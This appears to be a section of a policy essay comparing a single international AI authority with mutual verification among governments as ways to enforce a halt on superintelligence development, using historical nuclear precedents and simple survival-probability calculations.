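Under mutual verification, no single body has a monopoly on advanced AI. A government that abused its position would face rivals with their own experts, chips and armies. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) treats central institutions as a source of stability, but warns that too much centralization creates single points of failure and leads to crises of legitimacy when the central body makes mistakes.

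Mutual verification protects rival governments better than it protects everyone else. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher and colleagues admit that parts of their treaty, such as tracking researchers and concentrating AI infrastructure, could help authoritarian rulers. They argue that the present course is worse because it could leave superintelligence under the control of perhaps one to ten people. That is a good argument against letting the race continue, but supporters of a single authority could make it too. Smaller countries would also have to worry that the United States and China might stop checking each other and jointly dominate everyone else.

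A second advantage is that several governments check the evidence independently. A bribed official or a software bug in one inspectorate is less likely to hide a violation if other teams are looking too. However, several separate AI programs create more chances for an accident. If each of five programs had a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 4.9 percent. This is a serious objection to an agreement that only requires notice of large training runs. It is a much weaker objection to a halt, which prohibits everyone from doing the dangerous work.

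Governments might also accept mutual verification more readily than a single authority. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes it as extremely difficult to find or create a body that all major powers would trust with the necessary authority. Governments give up less under mutual verification, since each keeps its own data centers and can leave if the others cheat. But they may also find such an agreement easy to abandon, and they may agree only to a version too weak to help.

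Finally, under mutual verification nobody has to trust the rulers of a single body. Each government can rely on its own inspectors and equipment, but detection will deter cheating only if the other governments respond to it. A single authority would also have difficulty enforcing its rules against a great power. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that even a state with enormous advantages from AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If he is right, an international authority could not force the United States, China or Russia to obey it.

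### Is a strong treaty already a singleton?

A treaty that could permanently stop every government from building superintelligence would have to defeat any challenge to its rules. This might suggest that any regime strong enough to last is already a singleton, which would leave no real choice between mutual verification and a single authority.

Bostrom's definition of a singleton gives this argument some support, because even an effectively enforced moral code could count as one, provided it was prescriptive enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behavior across world society. Separate states could still exist, because a singleton can contain many independent agents with different goals.

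An AI treaty might meet the enforcement condition for a singleton, but a narrow one would probably not be prescriptive enough to count as one. A ban on large training runs does not determine how governments tax their citizens or where they draw their borders, both of which a singleton can control. A treaty might qualify if it expanded to cover every dangerous technology and no state could leave it.

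That settles only what to call the treaty, which matters much less than who commands force and who can remove the people in charge. The label is a poor guide to either. The Atomic Development Authority would have controlled all the world's bomb material with only a token guard. An American-Chinese agreement to bomb forbidden data centers in other countries would have no central ruler, but a small country could neither resist it nor vote out the leaders who run it.

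Negotiators should therefore be able to say who could order an attack under their proposal, who could dismiss that person, and what members could do if that person refused to leave. Members could do more about a refusal under mutual verification because each keeps its own forces, but those forces also mean that a failed agreement could lead to war.

### Scoring both against the criteria of 1946

The table rates the two arrangements on the six criteria that the consultants set out before recommending ownership. It assumes a mutual regime that caps the size of training runs. The ratings are rough judgments based on the evidence so far.

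| Criterion | Single authority | Mutual verification |
|---|---|---|
| Manageable enforcement | Fair: it must find hidden sites, and members must watch the authority | Poor today: inspectors must find hidden sites and check every declared one |
| Clear, early danger signals | Fair: any large outside cluster is a violation, but small ones are hard to find | Fair: the same applies if the treaty bans undeclared clusters |
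| Security if the system fails | Poor: members may have few chips or experts of their own | Good for the leading powers, poor for countries without chips |
| Beneficial uses | Good: it can carry out useful large runs under guard | Fair: a cap rules them out |
| Ability to cope with new dangers | Good, if members give up their vetoes | Poor: a major power can block stricter limits |
| Little rivalry in dangerous work | Good, though members would compete for control | Poor: rival programs continue |

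The authority does better on four criteria, the same on one and worse on one. The criteria shouldn't count equally, though, because the one on which it does worse may decide whether people can recover from a failure. The consultants tried to address that problem by spreading plants among nations, but with AI the warning after a seizure would be much shorter than they expected.

The criteria also leave out whether governments would agree to the system. The American plan of 1946 was written to satisfy the criteria and never came into operation. The NPT left far more under national control, yet its inspections have continued for over half a century.

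### How long each arrangement might last

Suppose an arrangement has the same chance *h* of collapsing every year. The chance that it survives for *t* years is:

(1 − h)^t

| Yearly chance of collapse | Survives 10 years | Survives 50 years | Survives 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 95% | 78% | 61% |
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 2% | 82% | 36% | 13% |
| 5% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |

Nobody knows how likely either system is to collapse in a given year. As an illustration, the chance might be 1 percent for a single authority and 2 percent for mutual verification, because rivals can withdraw. The authority would then have a 61 percent chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 36 percent for mutual verification.

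But some collapses are much worse than others. In a *recoverable breakdown*, inspections stop and the race resumes until governments negotiate a new agreement. In a *permanent loss*, someone builds an AI that nobody can control, or a ruler gains power that nobody can take back.

Suppose 80 percent of the authority's breakdowns would be permanent, because whoever captured it would control the world's only advanced AI program, but only 20 percent of the mutual regime's would be. The yearly chance of permanent loss is then 0.8 percent for the authority and 0.4 percent for the mutual regime. If governments promptly repair all the temporary breakdowns, the chance of avoiding permanent loss for 50 years is 67 percent with the authority and 82 percent with the mutual regime, even though the mutual regime breaks down twice as often.

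That result depends heavily on how long a breakdown lasts. If each year of unrestrained racing carried a 5 percent chance of permanent disaster, a three-year breakdown would carry a 14 percent chance and a ten-year breakdown a 40 percent chance. The two arrangements would be equally safe if each breakdown carried about a 29 percent chance of disaster. Racing would reach that level after about six and a half years at 5 percent a year, or after about a year and a half at 20 percent a year.

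People who expect a race to end quickly in disaster therefore have a good reason to prefer a single authority, if governments could create one. Mutual verification looks better to people who mainly fear that someone would capture the authority, or who think rivals could repair an agreement before it was too late.

### Temporary and permanent regimes

A temporary regime can tolerate a much higher yearly risk of collapse than a long-lasting one. A 90 percent chance of surviving for ten years requires a yearly risk of no more than about 1 percent, while the same chance of surviving for a century requires no more than about 0.1 percent.

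The risk may also grow as forbidden projects need fewer chips. If it started at 1 percent a year and grew by a twentieth each year, the chance of survival after ten years would be 88 percent, compared with 90 percent if the risk stayed constant. After 50 years it would be 12 percent, compared with 61 percent.

A ten-year regime could rely mainly on guards, cameras and the current chip supply chain. A permanent one would have to cope with new kinds of computers and with officials who had never seen the danger firsthand. It would also have to keep a way to correct its mistakes, which matters less if the obligations will soon end.

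Ending a regime safely is also a problem. If the parties know the expiry date, they may spend its last few years hoarding chips and preparing to race. A single authority would have to give up its data centers and its power, and its leaders could always claim that the danger was not over. A mutual regime is easier to end, but one party may want to end it too early.

Scher and colleagues would tie the end of their halt to conditions instead of a date. One condition might be several years of success in solving problems in *alignment*, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Others might be a consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored development project. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, so governments should prepare for a halt lasting decades. The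 proposal is temporary in principle but has to be nearly as durable as a permanent regime. They acknowledge that leaders might eventually have to choose between accepting the risk of a secret project elsewhere and leaving the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

### Mixed designs

Governments could combine the two arrangements by creating a joint inspectorate that collects and analyzes evidence but cannot command anyone. Nuclear safeguards already work somewhat like this. As *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) explains, the NPT contains the political and legal commitments, while the IAEA provides the technical staff and independent verification. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes Robinson's proposal for a similar AI agency under the United Nations, to be established by 2028 through negotiations between the United States and China.

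A joint inspectorate would give the parties common records and procedures without giving its director an army or a monopoly on AI. But *The Open-Weight Paradox* warns that diplomacy moves more slowly than AI and that industry might gain too much influence over the agency. Governments should also keep their own inspectors, so that they can still verify compliance if the agency becomes corrupt or paralyzed. The MIRI draft, for example, supports independent verification by the United States and China.

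A coalition of leading states could start sooner than a global body. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together without enforcing the pause elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years. A coalition could therefore begin with two members but would soon need to cover nearly everyone.

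Kreps and colleagues include a different coalition proposal, Vaynman and Volpe's "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. The cartel would enforce standards, such as distinct hardware, that distinguish military AI from civilian AI. Companies might join because governments could pay more for approved products and exclude other companies from valuable markets. The standards could make future inspections less intrusive, but they would not stop a company from training a dangerous civilian model.

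Countries outside a small coalition might see it as a single authority run jointly by its members. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting smaller states act together as one of the parties that must approve rule changes. This would give them some influence without giving each country a veto, though it could slow urgent changes.

Another mixture would rely on the built-in chip rules described earlier, which no single state could rewrite. Aarne and Petrie think that an agreement based on verification alone would probably be more stable, because if one side breaks it, the other can respond at once. Built-in rules might still restrain the honest side after a cheat had secretly learned to disable them, and the cheat could veto the update that would free its rivals' chips. Built-in rules would be safer only if a violation lasting a few hours could be decisive, which Aarne and Petrie do not currently find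 plausible.

A simple calculation shows why that delay matters. Suppose a government values winning the race at 1.5 times the existing balance of power, and values defeat and catastrophe at nothing. Suppose also that breaking the agreement first gives it a 75 percent chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. It should then keep the agreement if it sees at least an 11 percent chance that a race would end in catastrophe. If its rival's locked chips raise its chance of winning to 90 percent, that threshold rises to 26 percent.

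The mixture closest to the 1946 plan is a shared international project that does all the most advanced AI development while its members inspect one another for secret work. Aarne and Petrie call this a significant political demand, but they think something like it could grow out of agreements to share models or to let each bloc veto the others' development. Members could require several governments' approval before anyone started a training run or copied a model. This would slow the project down, but the delay would be acceptable because the project would have no rivals.

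A shared project makes the most sense as a way to end a halt, once researchers have good reason to think they can build more powerful AI safely. Before then, it would concentrate the danger without removing it. Members would also need a guarantee that the project's host could not keep the benefits for itself. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting each state run the finished model privately on its own protected chips, where others could not later withdraw it. States could not copy the model or remove its safeguards as long as the chips' protections held.
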